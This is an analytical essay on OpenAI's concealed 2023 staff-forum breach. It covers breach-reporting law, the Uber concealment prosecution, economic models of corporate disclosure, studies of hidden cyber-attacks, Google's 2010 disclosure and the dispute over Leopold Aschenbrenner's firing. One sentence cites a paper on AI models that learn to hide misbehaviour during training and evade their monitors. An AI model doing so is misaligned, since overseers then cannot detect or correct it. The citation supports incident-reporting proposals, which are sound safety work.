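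Calling the FBI can still help a company, probably most of all in working out who was responsible. A company can study its own logs and may trace an intruder to a rented server, but the firm that rents out the server doesn't have to hand over a customer's records. The FBI can get those records with a subpoena or a warrant, compare the intruder's methods with those in other cases, and ask police abroad for help. It was therefore much better able than OpenAI's executives to check their belief that no foreign government was involved.

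Reporting a breach can also protect other companies. Mascellino quotes Chris Butera, a senior CISA official, as saying that "one organization's detection is another's protection." If the hacker who breached OpenAI used a flaw in widely sold messaging software, rival AI companies may well have been vulnerable too. A company worried about publicity can report to CISA voluntarily, and a federal programme can shield what it submits from disclosure. So OpenAI had options besides telling the public or telling nobody outside the company.

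Finally, reporting a theft to law enforcement makes a prosecution possible. Breaking into a computer system and stealing trade secrets are both federal crimes. Trade secret theft carries up to 10 years in prison, or 15 if the thief meant to benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors generally have five years to bring such charges, so they could charge the person who broke into OpenAI's forum until some time in early 2028, if that person were identified.

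### Why Uber's silence was a crime

Joe Sullivan, who had run security at the ride-hailing company Uber, was convicted over a hidden breach only months before the all-hands meeting. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, was investigating a 2014 breach at Uber, and Sullivan testified to it under oath in November 2016. Ten days later, hackers emailed him to say that they had broken in again. They had taken data on 57 million riders and drivers, including about 600,000 driver's licence numbers.

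Uber paid the hackers $100,000 in bitcoin through its bug bounty programme, which is meant to reward researchers who report flaws. Sullivan had them sign non-disclosure agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data. Neither the FTC nor the public heard about the breach until November 2017, after Uber appointed a new chief executive. A San Francisco jury convicted Sullivan in October 2022, and a judge sentenced him to three years' probation in May 2023. An appeals court upheld the verdict in 2025.

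The jury found Sullivan guilty of obstructing the FTC's investigation, which was open while he was hiding a second breach of the kind under investigation. It also convicted him of misprision of a felony, an old offence that consists of knowing about a serious federal crime and taking active steps to conceal it. Failing to call the police is not enough for misprision, but the payment and the false agreements were active steps to conceal the crime.

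Uber had also broken the notification laws, because a name with a driver's licence number is on California's list. In 2018 it agreed to pay $148 million to settle with all 50 states and the District of Columbia.

On the published facts, OpenAI's conduct in April 2023 was very different from Sullivan's. Its executives told employees at an all-hands meeting, which would have been an unlikely choice if they were trying to hide a crime, and they informed the board. There is no public evidence that they paid the hacker or wrote anything false, or that a federal agency was then investigating the company's security. Sullivan was sentenced within weeks of the meeting, so anyone advising OpenAI on a breach that spring should have known what kind of concealment could be prosecuted.

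### The FTC's demand and the White House commitments

In July 2023 *The Washington Post* published a 20-page demand for information that the FTC had sent to OpenAI. The FTC was investigating, among other things, whether the company had used unfair or deceptive privacy or data security practices in offering products based on language models. The FTC asked specifically about the March bug.

It is debatable whether the FTC's wording also covered the forum breach. "Data security" is a broad term, and an investigator would want to know that someone had recently broken into the company's internal systems. But the FTC was concerned with harm to consumers, and OpenAI's lawyers could reasonably have argued that a theft of research from a staff forum, with no customer data involved, was irrelevant to that concern. OpenAI's answers have not been published, so the FTC may have known about the breach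 a year before the public did.

OpenAI had been free to say nothing about the breach, but the demand required it to answer the FTC's questions truthfully. Knowingly hiding a breach that those questions covered would have looked much more like the Sullivan case.

The same month, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to invest in cybersecurity and in safeguards against insiders to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". They also promised to work towards sharing information with each other and with governments about safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.

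These commitments did not include a promise to report break-ins. The security commitment covered model weights, which the hacker apparently never reached, but not algorithmic secrets. "Attempts to circumvent safeguards" most naturally means users tricking a model into giving forbidden answers. The commitments also applied only to future models more powerful than those already released, and OpenAI made them three months after its executives had told the staff about the theft. A company that took information sharing seriously might have told the government about the forum breach then, but the commitments did not require it.

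### How firm is "no duty to report"?

Neither federal measure, the SEC rule or CIRCIA, imposed any reporting duty in the spring of 2023, and no new information about the stolen messages could change that.

Whether personal data laws required OpenAI to report the theft depends on facts that only OpenAI has. One message containing an employee's passport number or a customer's password could have created a duty to notify that person. The stolen material reportedly contained no customer data, which makes such a duty less likely but does not rule it out.

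The biggest unknown is whether OpenAI's contracts required it to report the theft. Business customers often require suppliers to tell them about security incidents, but usually only those involving the customer's own data. Microsoft, however, had rights to use OpenAI's research, so it had good reason to ask for notice if any was stolen. The full agreement between the companies is not public. If OpenAI had cyber insurance, the policy would normally have required it to notify the insurer promptly as well.

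None of these possible duties would have required OpenAI to tell the public. At most, they would have required it to inform some employees, a regulator, a business partner or an insurer. Almost certainly, then, no general law required public disclosure of the theft, but it is much less certain that OpenAI had no duty to notify anyone.

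## Why would a company keep such a theft secret?

No law required public disclosure, so OpenAI's executives could weigh the harm of an announcement to the company against the risk of staying silent. Economists have studied that choice since the early 1980s, mostly to explain why managers keep bad news from investors. Their theory explains fairly well why a company would hide a theft of research from the public, but less well why OpenAI didn't call the FBI.

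### When silence gives the bad news away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom, in separate papers, argued that sellers shouldn't gain by staying silent about the quality of their products. Suppose sellers know how good their products are, on a scale from 1 to 5, and can prove it at no cost. A seller with a 5 says so. Buyers then know that anyone who says nothing has a 4 or less, so sellers with a 4 do better by speaking up than by being grouped with worse ones. Sellers with a 3 and then a 2 follow for the same reason, in a process economists call unravelling. Only sellers with a 1 have no reason to speak, so buyers assume that a silent seller has a 1.

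*Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) reports a laboratory experiment on disclosure with 324 people over 45 rounds. One player received a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it or keep quiet, but could not lie. The other player then guessed the number. The first player earned more when the guess was high, and the second earned more when it was accurate. About 95% of players with a 4 or 5 showed their number, but most players with a 2 hid it. They earned more by hiding it because the guessers were too trusting and guessed too high when they saw nothing. Guessers became sceptical enough only in a version where players took turns in both roles and learned the true number after every round.

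People outside an AI company rarely get feedback like that. If they trust a company that has reported no breach, they usually never find out whether one occurred.

Unravelling can't begin when the news is about a stolen secret, because the companies with good news would have to go first by proving that nobody had stolen from them. No company can prove that, since a clean record may only mean that nobody noticed the intruder. Companies that have had no theft therefore say nothing, so a company that has had one can stay silent without standing out.

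### Why bad news stays hidden

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, argued that managers can hold back news, even when releasing it would not hurt the business itself, because outsiders often don't know whether they have any. Outsiders can't assume that every silent company is hiding bad news, since most have nothing to tell.

Investors can still mark a silent company down slightly, by the chance that it is hiding a break-in multiplied by the average damage from hidden break-ins. If they see a 5% chance and the average damage is $100 million, silence lowers the company's market value by $5 million. A manager would then do better to announce a break-in that did $2 million of damage, because disclosing it would lower the value by less than silence does, but would keep quiet about one that did $80 million. Companies therefore hide only their larger break-ins.

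OpenAI had no public share price in 2023, but investors, customers and recruits still had to judge the company, and probably few of them suspected a break-in. The notification laws may even have reassured them. People who believe companies must report break-ins will take silence as good news if they don't know that those laws cover personal data and not research.

Robert Verrecchia showed in 1983 that companies also stay silent when telling is costly, even if outsiders know there is something to tell. Imagine many companies whose true values are spread evenly between zero and $100 million, and suppose that revealing a company's value costs it $10 million. If every company worth less than some threshold t stays silent, investors will value a silent company at the average of that group, t/2. A company exactly at the threshold gains nothing either way, so

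t − 10 = t/2, which gives t = 20.

Companies worth less than $20 million stay silent. If revealing the value costs $20 million, companies worth less than $40 million stay silent. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richarson, 2001) gives Verrecchia's general result that this threshold rises with the cost of disclosure.

If a company announces the theft of a trade secret, customers may worry and lawyers may sue. Other hackers learn that the company's chat system held something worth stealing, and rivals learn that the secret may be for sale. Even the thief, who might not have understood the material, may learn that it is valuable.

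Verrecchia pointed out that such costs can shrink over time, which would explain why some companies delay bad news rather than never disclosing it. The stolen OpenAI research had probably lost most of its value by early 2024, so the company could have announced the theft then with much less risk of helping a rival, though it would also have had to explain the delay.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are hypothetical. A thief has stolen research from a company. Announcing the theft would cost the company $50 million in lawsuits, lost contracts and staff time. If it stays silent, there is a 0.2 probability that the story gets out anyway. It would then lose $100 million, because people would be angry about the concealment as well as the theft. The expected cost of silence is

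0.2 × $100 million = $20 million.

That is less than $50 million, so the company stays silent.

If a warning were worth $60 million to others, such as rivals that use the same messaging software, disclosure would be better overall by $30 million, because it costs the company $30 million more than silence. But the company has no financial reason to count the benefit to others, since it receives none of it. Economists call this an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people other than the one making the decision.

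A government could fine companies that conceal thefts, but a company pays only if someone finds out. Suppose disclosing a theft would cost the company $50 million, while concealing it would cost $100 million if it were exposed, with a 20% chance of exposure. The fine would have to be at least $150 million to make concealment as expensive as disclosure on average, since 0.2 × ($100 million + $150 million) = $50 million. If the chance of exposure were 50%, the average costs would be equal without a fine.

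| Situation | Cost of telling | Expected cost of silence | What the company does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine, exposure probability 0.2 | $50 million | $20 million | Stays silent |
| Fine of $100 million, probability 0.2 | $50 million | $40 million | Stays silent |
| Fine of $150 million, probability 0.2 | $50 million | $50 million | Indifferent |
| No fine, probability 0.5 | $50 million | $50 million | Indifferent |
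| Fine of $50 million, probability 0.5 | $50 million | $75 million | Tells |

Anything that makes exposure more likely, such as audits, persistent reporters or whistleblowers, therefore lets a government rely on smaller fines. Lowering the cost of disclosure would also help. If the company could report the theft confidentially for less than $20 million, and the report protected it from later accusations of concealment, it would report without any threat.

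In the example, the chance of exposure is fixed, but a company can lower it by telling fewer people. OpenAI's executives instead told a few hundred employees, any of whom could have talked to a reporter.

The example also treats the company as one person. An announcement hurts the executives in charge immediately, while exposure may come after they have left, so they may prefer silence even when the company would be better off disclosing the theft. If a company reports its failures, people may also believe it the next time it says something is harmless, and the example leaves out this benefit. Finally, executives might think they owe others a warning whatever the consequences.

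### What companies do with breaches

Researchers can study only the hidden breaches that someone eventually uncovers. *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?* (Amir, Levi and Livne, 2018) covers 276 attacks on 156 publicly traded American companies between 2010 and 2015. In 143 cases, the company announced the attack before outsiders discovered it, or at the same time. In 47 cases, an outsider discovered an attack that the company had known about for at least two days and had not disclosed. In the other 86, the company called the attack immaterial or did not respond to reports of it.

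When a company announced an attack, its share price fell by an average of 0.33% over three days and 0.72% over a month. When an outsider exposed an attack the company had hidden, the falls were 1.47% and 3.56%. If the company had kept quiet for at least two weeks, the fall over the month was 4.83%.

Dye's theory predicts this if companies hide their worst attacks. The bigger falls could also be investors punishing the concealment. But the hidden attacks also scored worse on a severity index based on the type of data, the number of records and the source of the breach. They looked worse on the companies' own damage estimates too, though only a small part of the sample had them.

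Amir and colleagues then used Dye's model to estimate how suspicious investors have to be before managers speak up. They assumed that the losses managers announce are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss they are willing to announce, which makes that largest loss twice the average. Dividing it by the average loss from a hidden attack gives

(2 × 0.72) / 3.56 ≈ 0.40.

On this estimate, managers disclose an attack when investors already see about a 40% chance that the company is hiding one. The figure is rough, and the true threshold is higher if part of the fall after exposure was punishment for concealment. In the spring of 2023, outsiders surely saw a far lower chance that OpenAI was hiding an attack.

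These averages can't show what a particular company would have lost by announcing its attack, because the hidden attacks were worse to begin with. If an announcement always cost 0.72% and exposure 3.56%, a company would gain from silence only if the chance of exposure were below about 20%. But if announcing one of the hidden attacks would have cost 2%, silence would have paid at any chance of exposure below about 56%.

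They are also a poor match for a theft of research. About three-quarters of the attacks exposed confidential information such as card numbers, medical records or passwords. The researchers put thefts of intellectual property and service outages together in a group of only 58 attacks. Share prices fell most in that group, by an average of 0.77% over the days around the news, compared with 0.30% for leaks of confidential information, but there is no separate figure for stolen research.

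The same study compares the roughly 300 attacks that public companies disclosed in those years with more than 20,000 breaches that Verizon counted across the American private sector. That gap overstates how much companies conceal, since most American companies aren't publicly traded.

Companies that keep quiet usually say that the attack was immaterial. *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) argues that the true reason is probably fear of lawsuits, which follow disclosure almost automatically. But it also reports that high-tech companies, which it treats as the most likely to be sued, were more willing to disclose, perhaps because shareholders can also sue over concealment. Companies that stayed silent tended to have weaker governance and fewer stock analysts following them. OpenAI, as a private company, got little attention from stock analysts.

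Some managers also profit from the secret. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant insider trading when companies withheld news of attacks. Managers were less likely to trade on the information where state law clearly required them to report than where reporting was left to their discretion. OpenAI's shares were not publicly traded, and nothing suggests that its executives profited from the silence. The finding is relevant here mainly as evidence that a clear duty to report changes how managers behave.

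Shareholders seem to forgive a hack quickly. Tosun's *Cyber-attacks and Stock Market Activity* found that prices fall and trading rises when a company's first hack becomes public, but that the reaction is short-lived. Changes to the companies' own policies lasted longer, up to five years.

### Would forcing companies to report work?

A legal duty to report won't accomplish much if nobody checks. Laube and Böhme (2015), in *The Economics of Mandatory Security Breach Reporting to Authorities*, modelled two companies that must report breaches to an authority. Reporting costs a company D, in paperwork and possible publicity. If it doesn't report, an auditor may find the breach, and the company then pays D plus a sanction S. It reports only if the probability of an audit is at least

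D / (D + S).

If no one audits, companies won't report, however large the sanction. If the sanction equals the cost of reporting, the authority has to audit half of all companies to get them to report. Germany had about 80,000 companies with more than 50 employees in 2012, so enforcing reporting among them would have taken over 40,000 audits in each period. The same threshold applies in the worked example above, where exposure costs the company the $50 million it would have lost by telling, plus another $50 million for having concealed the theft. The company therefore tells only if the chance of exposure is at least one half.

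The authority could raise the sanction and audit less. But an auditor who finds an unreported breach cannot tell whether the company hid it or never noticed it. If companies miss one breach in five, as Laube and Böhme assumed for their figures, heavy sanctions would punish many that did not know they had been breached. They concluded that mandatory reporting is most reasonable when breaches spread easily between companies, reporting costs little, companies detect breaches reliably, and the authority turns reports into useful advice.

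That result comes from a simple model, and nobody has tested it on AI companies, but it suggests that the value of a report from OpenAI would have depended on how the hacker got in. A warning about a flaw in widely used software would have helped other companies far more than news of one guessed password.

### OpenAI's two reasons

According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser article, the executives kept the theft secret because the hacker took no customer or partner data, and because they did not consider it a national security threat, since the hacker was a private individual.

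"No customer data" is a sensible reason for not writing to customers, and it is roughly the test that notification laws use. A customer can change a leaked password, but a ChatGPT subscriber could have done nothing about a stolen training recipe. A warning might still have been useful to others, whether or not the hacker took customer data. Other AI companies might have wanted to check their own chat systems, and Microsoft was paying for much of the research. The American government was trying to slow China's progress in AI and had restricted exports of advanced chips in October 2022.

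The belief that the hacker had "no known ties" to a foreign government is reassuring only if someone looked hard for ties, and OpenAI has published no evidence that anyone did.

Governments also hire private hackers. In 2017 American prosecutors charged two officers of Russia's FSB intelligence service over a huge breach at Yahoo. They also charged Karim Baratov, a Canadian whom the officers had paid to break into email accounts. Baratov pleaded guilty and said he hadn't known who his customers were. An investigator who found only Baratov could honestly have described him as a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government.

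A thief working alone can still sell what they took to a foreign government or company, or publish it. In September 2022, a few months before the forum breach, a British teenager broke into the games company Rockstar and posted about 90 clips of its unreleased game *Grand Theft Auto VI*. Rockstar publicly confirmed the intrusion the next day, but it had little choice because the clips were already all over the internet. If OpenAI's hacker had posted the forum discussions in the same way, every foreign laboratory could have read them, despite the hacker's lack of government ties.

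Even if the executives were right about who the hacker worked for, they could infer very little from that about where the research would end up. It was reasonable for them to worry less, but not to stop asking where the research might go.

The two reasons also give only weak support for keeping the theft secret. If it was nearly harmless, announcing it should have done the company little harm. The executives could answer that "hacker steals OpenAI secrets" is an alarming headline however little the hacker took, and they may well be right. But then their real reason for secrecy would have been to avoid bad publicity.

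### The best case for silence

There are better arguments for silence than the two the sources reported. One is that publicity attracts copycats. An announcement that somebody had found valuable research in OpenAI's chat system would have encouraged others to try, which could have been dangerous if the company had not yet fixed the weakness.

Security researchers deal with this problem by privately telling the software maker about a flaw and usually publishing it only when a fix is available. *Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) recommends something similar for AI developers. The paper is mostly about AI models that learn to hide misbehaviour during training, but it also recommends that developers report incidents and near misses to an independent body, including how long detection and attribution took, while leaving out details that would help a model evade its monitors. OpenAI could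 have done the same in 2023 by telling the government and rival companies about the break-in confidentially and announcing it publicly later. The company says it fixed the underlying issue, so the danger from copycats was a reason to delay the announcement until the fix was made, but not until a newspaper called.

Another argument for secrecy is that publicity can ruin an investigation. A thief who thinks that nobody has noticed may come back, try to sell the material or boast about it. This argument would be strong if the FBI had been working on the case, but OpenAI had not informed it. The company could have been running its own investigation, although telling the entire staff about the breach would have risked exposing it. Investigations don't seem to explain much silence at other companies either. Amir and colleagues checked whether law enforcement had asked companies to delay disclosing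 any of the 47 withheld attacks in their study and found no such requests.

The strongest argument for secrecy is that outsiders could have done little with the news. They couldn't change a stolen training recipe as they could a stolen password. The company believed that no foreign government was involved, but an announcement could still have caused public alarm about Chinese spies and done harm, including to Chinese employees at American AI companies. If the hacker got in through a mistake specific to OpenAI, a public announcement in April 2023 might have been of little use to anyone. This is a fair defence of not telling the public, but it doesn't justify the failure to tell law enforcement, which could have looked for the thief.

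### Google told the public in 2010

Google faced a similar choice and disclosed the theft. It detected an attack on its corporate systems in mid-December 2009, and on 12 January 2010 it announced in *A new approach to China* (2010) that the attack had come from China and had led to the theft of its intellectual property. Google had also found that the attackers had targeted at least twenty other large companies, in industries from finance to chemicals, and said it was notifying them and working with the American authorities.

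Google announced where the attack on it had come from before it was certain who was responsible. Villeneuve (2010), in *Google's New Approach*, noted the next day that the Chinese government's part in the attack was unclear. OpenAI could likewise have announced the theft and said that it believed, but wasn't sure, that the hacker had acted alone.

Other companies could act on Google's disclosure. Adobe disclosed an attack on its own network the same day. Within two days, researchers had traced the attacks to a previously unknown flaw in Microsoft's Internet Explorer browser, and Microsoft released an emergency fix on 21 January. Millions of people who had never heard of the theft were safer as a result. The worked example values this sort of benefit at $60 million, and Google could not have known its full size when it decided to disclose the theft.

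The comparison is somewhat unfair to OpenAI. Google knew that the attackers had hit many other companies, so a warning was obviously useful, while OpenAI may have had no sign of other victims. Google also had a political reason to speak, because the attackers had tried to get into the Gmail accounts of Chinese human rights activists. In the same statement, it announced that it was no longer willing to censor its Chinese search results. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman replied a week later that foreign companies had to obey China's laws and that "Google is no exception", according to *Chinese Official Calls Chinese Internet "Open" in Response to Google Issue* (2010), published by the CECC, a US government commission on China. Google moved its Chinese search service to Hong Kong in March and lost most of its business on the mainland because of its stand on censorship, not because it had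 admitted the theft.

Google didn't say what the thieves had taken. *The New York Times* reported in April 2010 that they had reached the software behind Google's password system. Most of the other victims never came forward. Google's example shows that a large technology company could admit a theft of research within weeks, without proof of who did it and without giving away the research, but it doesn't show that companies normally do so.

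### What exposure cost OpenAI

OpenAI doesn't seem to have suffered much for its silence when the story came out in July 2024. That October, investors put $6.6 billion into the company at a valuation of $157 billion, up from about $86 billion earlier in the year. ChatGPT had more than 200 million weekly users by the end of August, twice as many as the previous November. No public report describes a customer leaving because of the forum breach or a regulator punishing OpenAI for it. The five senators' letter is the only official response on record.

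Exposure may still have hurt OpenAI. Investors were eager to own part of a leading AI company in 2024, and they might have paid even more without the story. A valuation also doesn't show whether officials became less willing to trust the company on security. And OpenAI was lucky that the stolen research was old by the time the story came out. If the breach had become public in May 2023, while rivals could still use the material, it might have done much more harm.

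Still, if OpenAI lost so little after hiding the theft for over a year, it would probably have lost little by announcing it in April 2023, which weakens any defence of the silence based on cost. Unfortunately, such small losses also give the next company less reason to disclose a theft. In the worked example, if exposure costs $10 million instead of $100 million, the expected cost of silence falls to $2 million, and the company will keep quiet unless disclosure costs even less.

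## What did OpenAI's staff and management disagree about?

OpenAI's employees heard about the theft more than a year before the public did, and some of them took it more seriously than the executives had. According to Metz's article in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the news made some staff fear that China or another adversary could steal the company's technology, and it led people to ask how seriously OpenAI treated security.

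Leopold Aschenbrenner is the only person who has described the disagreement in detail under his own name. He gave his side in a podcast interview in June 2024, about two months after OpenAI fired him. OpenAI replied a month later with a short statement from a spokesperson. In September, a second former employee, William Saunders, told the Senate about weaknesses in the company's security, but he did not discuss the forum breach or Aschenbrenner.

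### The memo and the warning

In 2023 Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo about OpenAI's security, which he considered "egregiously insufficient" to stop foreign actors from stealing model weights or key algorithmic secrets. He told Patel that most of the colleagues and leaders who first read it called it helpful. A "major security incident", which he did not describe, later prompted him to send the memo to a couple of board members.

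Within days, he says, leadership made it very clear that they were unhappy he had shared the memo with the board, apparently because the directors had started pressing them about security. Human resources then gave him an official warning for sharing it. By his account, the HR employee also told him that worrying about spying by the Chinese Communist Party was racist. He admitted to Patel that he could probably have been more diplomatic.

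Neither he nor OpenAI has published the memo or the warning, so outsiders have only his word for what he wrote. A memo asking for better security would deserve a different response from one casting suspicion on colleagues.

### How OpenAI came to fire him

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, and nearly all the staff signed a letter demanding that the directors resign. Altman returned within days. Aschenbrenner was one of the few who didn't sign. He thought the board had lost the employees' trust and should probably resign, but objected that the letter did not call for an independent board. The news site The Information described him as an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had taken part in the attempt to remove Altman.

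OpenAI promoted Aschenbrenner a few months before it fired him. In the spring of 2024, a lawyer took him aside for a conversation that quickly turned hostile. Aschenbrenner says the lawyer asked about his views on AGI (AI that can do anything the human brain can), how secure it would need to be, whether the government should be involved, what he had done during the November crisis, and whether he and the superalignment team were loyal to the company. OpenAI went through his digital records, spoke to a couple of his colleagues and fired him.

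The main charge against Aschenbrenner was leaking. In about September 2023 he wrote a brainstorming document on the safety and security measures needed on the way to AGI, and sent it to three outside researchers for comments. He says he first removed a reference to a future computing cluster. The document also linked to internal slides, but the link did not work for outsiders. When he pressed OpenAI to say what was confidential, it pointed to a line about planning for AGI by 2027 or 2028 and not setting timelines for preparedness.

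The company also had some smaller complaints. It said he had not been forthcoming, because he could not at first remember who had received the document. It also disliked that he discussed policy with outsiders, including someone at a think tank whom he had told that AGI would become a government project.

Aschenbrenner says OpenAI told him explicitly that the security memo was why this was "a firing and not a warning". When Patel asked whether that meant sending the memo to the board, Aschenbrenner said he was referring to the warning he had received for it. His claim is narrower than some coverage suggests. Transformer's headline, *OpenAI employee says he was fired for raising security concerns to board*, leaves out the leak allegation, though the article covers it. Goldman wrote that Aschenbrenner considered the memo the real reason, but in the transcript he calls it "a major reason". If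 his account is right, the shared document alone would have led to a warning, not a firing.

He also told Patel that OpenAI offered him equity worth close to $1 million when he left, and that he turned it down because he didn't want to sign the exit agreement that came with it.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI did not respond when Transformer asked for comment in June 2024. In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted that the company had still not responded after more than a week, but he also reminded readers that they had heard only one side. The silence means little, because companies rarely discuss why they fired someone, especially someone who might sue.

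Bourgeois, the spokesperson, told the *Times* in July that OpenAI appreciated the concerns Aschenbrenner had raised and that "this did not lead to his separation". She said the company disagreed with many of his later claims, including those about its security, and that it had dealt with the incident and told the board before he joined.

OpenAI has a reasonable case even if Aschenbrenner's account is accurate. The company had secrets worth stealing. Aschenbrenner had a formal warning on his record and had sent an internal document to outsiders, and he could not immediately say who had it. Many employers would fire someone for that. His complaint about strict document rules is also weakened by his own view that OpenAI was careless with its secrets. According to The Information, OpenAI fired a second researcher, Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking at the same time, so the inquiry may not have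 been aimed at Aschenbrenner or his memo. But Izmailov had also spent time on the safety team, so a suspicious reader could see the two firings as aimed at safety researchers.

The two accounts contradict each other less than they seem to. OpenAI denies that Aschenbrenner's concerns led to his dismissal. Aschenbrenner says a prior warning led to it, and that he received the warning for taking his concerns to the board. A personnel department might well treat what he said and whom he said it to as separate matters. But if OpenAI disciplined him for showing directors a security memo, and then cited that discipline when it fired him, raising the concern contributed to his dismissal, and Bourgeois's denial would be true only in a narrow, technical sense. Her statement does not mention the warning, and outsiders would learn more from her confirming or denying that it existed than from anything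 else she said.

### When did Aschenbrenner join?

Aschenbrenner says the incident happened after he wrote his memo, but OpenAI says it was over before he joined. No public source gives the month he started, though his remarks narrow it down.

The best guess is that Aschenbrenner joined OpenAI in late spring or early summer 2023. He told Patel that he was "right before my cliff" when he left, meaning the point, usually after a year, when start-up employees first own some of their equity. Patel said Aschenbrenner had spent less than a year at the company. If OpenAI used the usual twelve months, he can't have started before April 2023. He can't have started much after September either, because by then he was writing the document he later shared from his OpenAI account. Patel also places him on the original superalignment team, which OpenAI announced in July.

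| When | What happened | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | A hacker takes details from the staff forum | Two anonymous sources in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser text |
| April 2023 | Executives tell the staff | The same two sources |
| Between April and September 2023 | Aschenbrenner joins OpenAI | Worked out from his remarks to Patel |
| July 2023 | The company announces the superalignment team | OpenAI |
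| 2023, month unknown | Aschenbrenner circulates his memo; a "major security incident" follows a few weeks later; he sends the memo to directors | Aschenbrenner |
| About September 2023 | He writes the brainstorming document | Aschenbrenner |
| April 2024 | OpenAI fires him | Both sides |

Aschenbrenner's own remarks therefore support OpenAI on the date. The forum breach was over before he could have written a memo as an employee, so it did not happen a few weeks after the memo.

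Metz's order of events is broadly consistent with Aschenbrenner's. Metz wrote that Aschenbrenner sent the board a memo after the breach. Aschenbrenner also says that he went to the board after an incident, but adds that he had written the memo and shown it to colleagues some weeks earlier. Fortune (2024) wrote that the breach led Aschenbrenner to send the memo, whereas Metz had written only that he sent it afterward. Fortune did not mention that colleagues had already seen it.

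### One incident or two?

The accounts are easiest to reconcile if there were two incidents, the forum breach and another later in 2023 that has never become public. Everyone's statements would then make sense as worded. It would also explain why Aschenbrenner went to the directors when he did, since they already knew about the forum breach. Metz would have been wrong to connect the podcast with the breach, and Bourgeois would have been answering the question he asked her, with no reason to volunteer a second incident.

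Nobody has described a second incident, but that is only weak evidence against one, because the forum breach stayed out of the press for over a year. Still, the evidence for one is almost entirely one man's phrasing in a very long interview.

Aschenbrenner may instead have meant the forum breach and heard about it late. He could have missed the April meeting, written his memo in the summer and then learned of the theft from a colleague. He would then have said the incident "occurred" when he meant that he found out about it. People do talk like that, particularly about something their former employer hasn't made public. But a few hundred people had known about the breach since April, and someone working on security would probably have heard about it quickly.

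The least likely explanation is that he misremembered, and wrote the memo because of the breach. He told Patel that leaders liked the memo, and that something then happened that led him to take it to the board. If he already knew about the breach when he started writing, this account no longer explains why he later went to the board.

The footnote that withdrew a link from Patel's transcript doesn't settle this, because it doesn't identify what the link led to. If the link was there when the interview came out on 4 June 2024, it can't have led to Metz's article, which didn't exist yet. If Patel added the link in July, it may well have led to that article, and the footnote would amount to a denial that the forum breach was the incident Aschenbrenner had in mind.

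Aschenbrenner's wording best fits two separate incidents, but that is weak evidence for accusing OpenAI of hiding another breach. A second breach would mean the company kept two major security failures from the public in a single year. If he was talking about the forum breach, it can't have proved his warning right, because it happened before he gave the warning and OpenAI says it had already fixed the cause by then.

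### Was OpenAI's security good enough?

Aschenbrenner told Patel that stealing an AI company's secrets would be "extremely easy", and that OpenAI had the security one would expect of a start-up. He said leaders would tell him that security was their first priority, but they did not prioritise it when basic measures required serious resources or trade-offs. He did not think OpenAI was unusual. He thought Google probably had the best protection of any AI developer, yet its DeepMind laboratory had just published a scale of security levels from zero to four and, he said, put itself at zero.

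In the forum breach, at least one outsider got into a system full of research, but the hacker apparently never reached the models, so the breach doesn't show that they were poorly protected. William Saunders, who had spent three years on OpenAI's technical staff, told a Senate subcommittee in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024) that for long periods the company's systems had vulnerabilities that would have let him, or hundreds of other engineers, get around access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Access controls are the rules and software that decide which employee can open which files. He said OpenAI claimed in public to take security seriously but did not make it a priority internally.

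Saunders gave no dates and did not say whether the company had since fixed the problems. But GPT-4 reportedly finished its main training in 2022, and Saunders had left by June 2024, when he signed an open letter as a former employee. The weaknesses he described must therefore have existed at some point in the two years around the forum breach.

He was talking about insiders, which is a different danger from a hacker in a chat system. But if hundreds of engineers could take the weights, an outsider who stole one engineer's login might have been able to take them too. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the possibility makes the executives' reassurance in April 2023 less comforting. It's unclear how much good defences had to do with the hacker not reaching the most valuable systems.

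Saunders is not an entirely independent witness. He worked on the same problems as Aschenbrenner and resigned because he lost faith in the company. But he was describing his own access, and lying to Congress is a crime.

OpenAI does not appear to have answered Saunders's testimony in public. Its closest statement came two months earlier, when Matt Knight, its head of security, told the *Times* that the company was "on a journey" to understand the risks and become more resilient. That statement doesn't address whether engineers could have stolen GPT-4. Saunders told the senators that OpenAI would say it was improving, but that he and others who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time.

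OpenAI had begun to change by July 2024. It had set up a Safety and Security Committee and appointed Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency, to both the committee and its board. His appointment suggests that the company had accepted that spying was a problem.

On this evidence, the critics were probably right that OpenAI's security in 2023 was too weak for what it was protecting. Whether it was "egregiously" weak depends on the attacker. Aschenbrenner's memo was about governments, and no AI company at the time could have kept out a determined government.

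### Was it fair to worry about Chinese spies?

The worry about the Chinese government was plainly reasonable. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser article calls fears of a Chinese link to hacks of American technology companies "not unreasonable". It cites June 2024 testimony by Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, that Chinese hackers had used his company's systems to attack federal networks.

Aschenbrenner told Patel about a case inside the AI industry, in which a man got AI code past his employer's monitoring by pasting it into Apple's Notes app and exporting it as a PDF. The man was Linwei Ding, a Google engineer whom prosecutors charged in March 2024 with stealing trade secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies. A San Francisco jury convicted him in January 2026.

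The HR employee may have had a real concern, if Aschenbrenner reported the remark correctly, though Mowshowitz called it "totally absurd". The US Justice Department had ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, in February 2022, after complaints that it cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent. OpenAI employed many researchers born in China. Federal and California law forbade it to turn people away because of their nationality, and Knight told the *Times* that the company needed the best minds available, even though this brought "some risks".

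Someone can worry about Chinese intelligence without suspecting Chinese colleagues, and most useful measures, such as tighter access controls and better monitoring, apply equally to everyone. Calling the memo racist was wrong if it asked for measures like those, but HR had a duty to object if it singled out employees by origin. Aschenbrenner's description mentions only foreign actors, and the leaders who first read the memo apparently saw no problem with it.

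### Could he go straight to the board?

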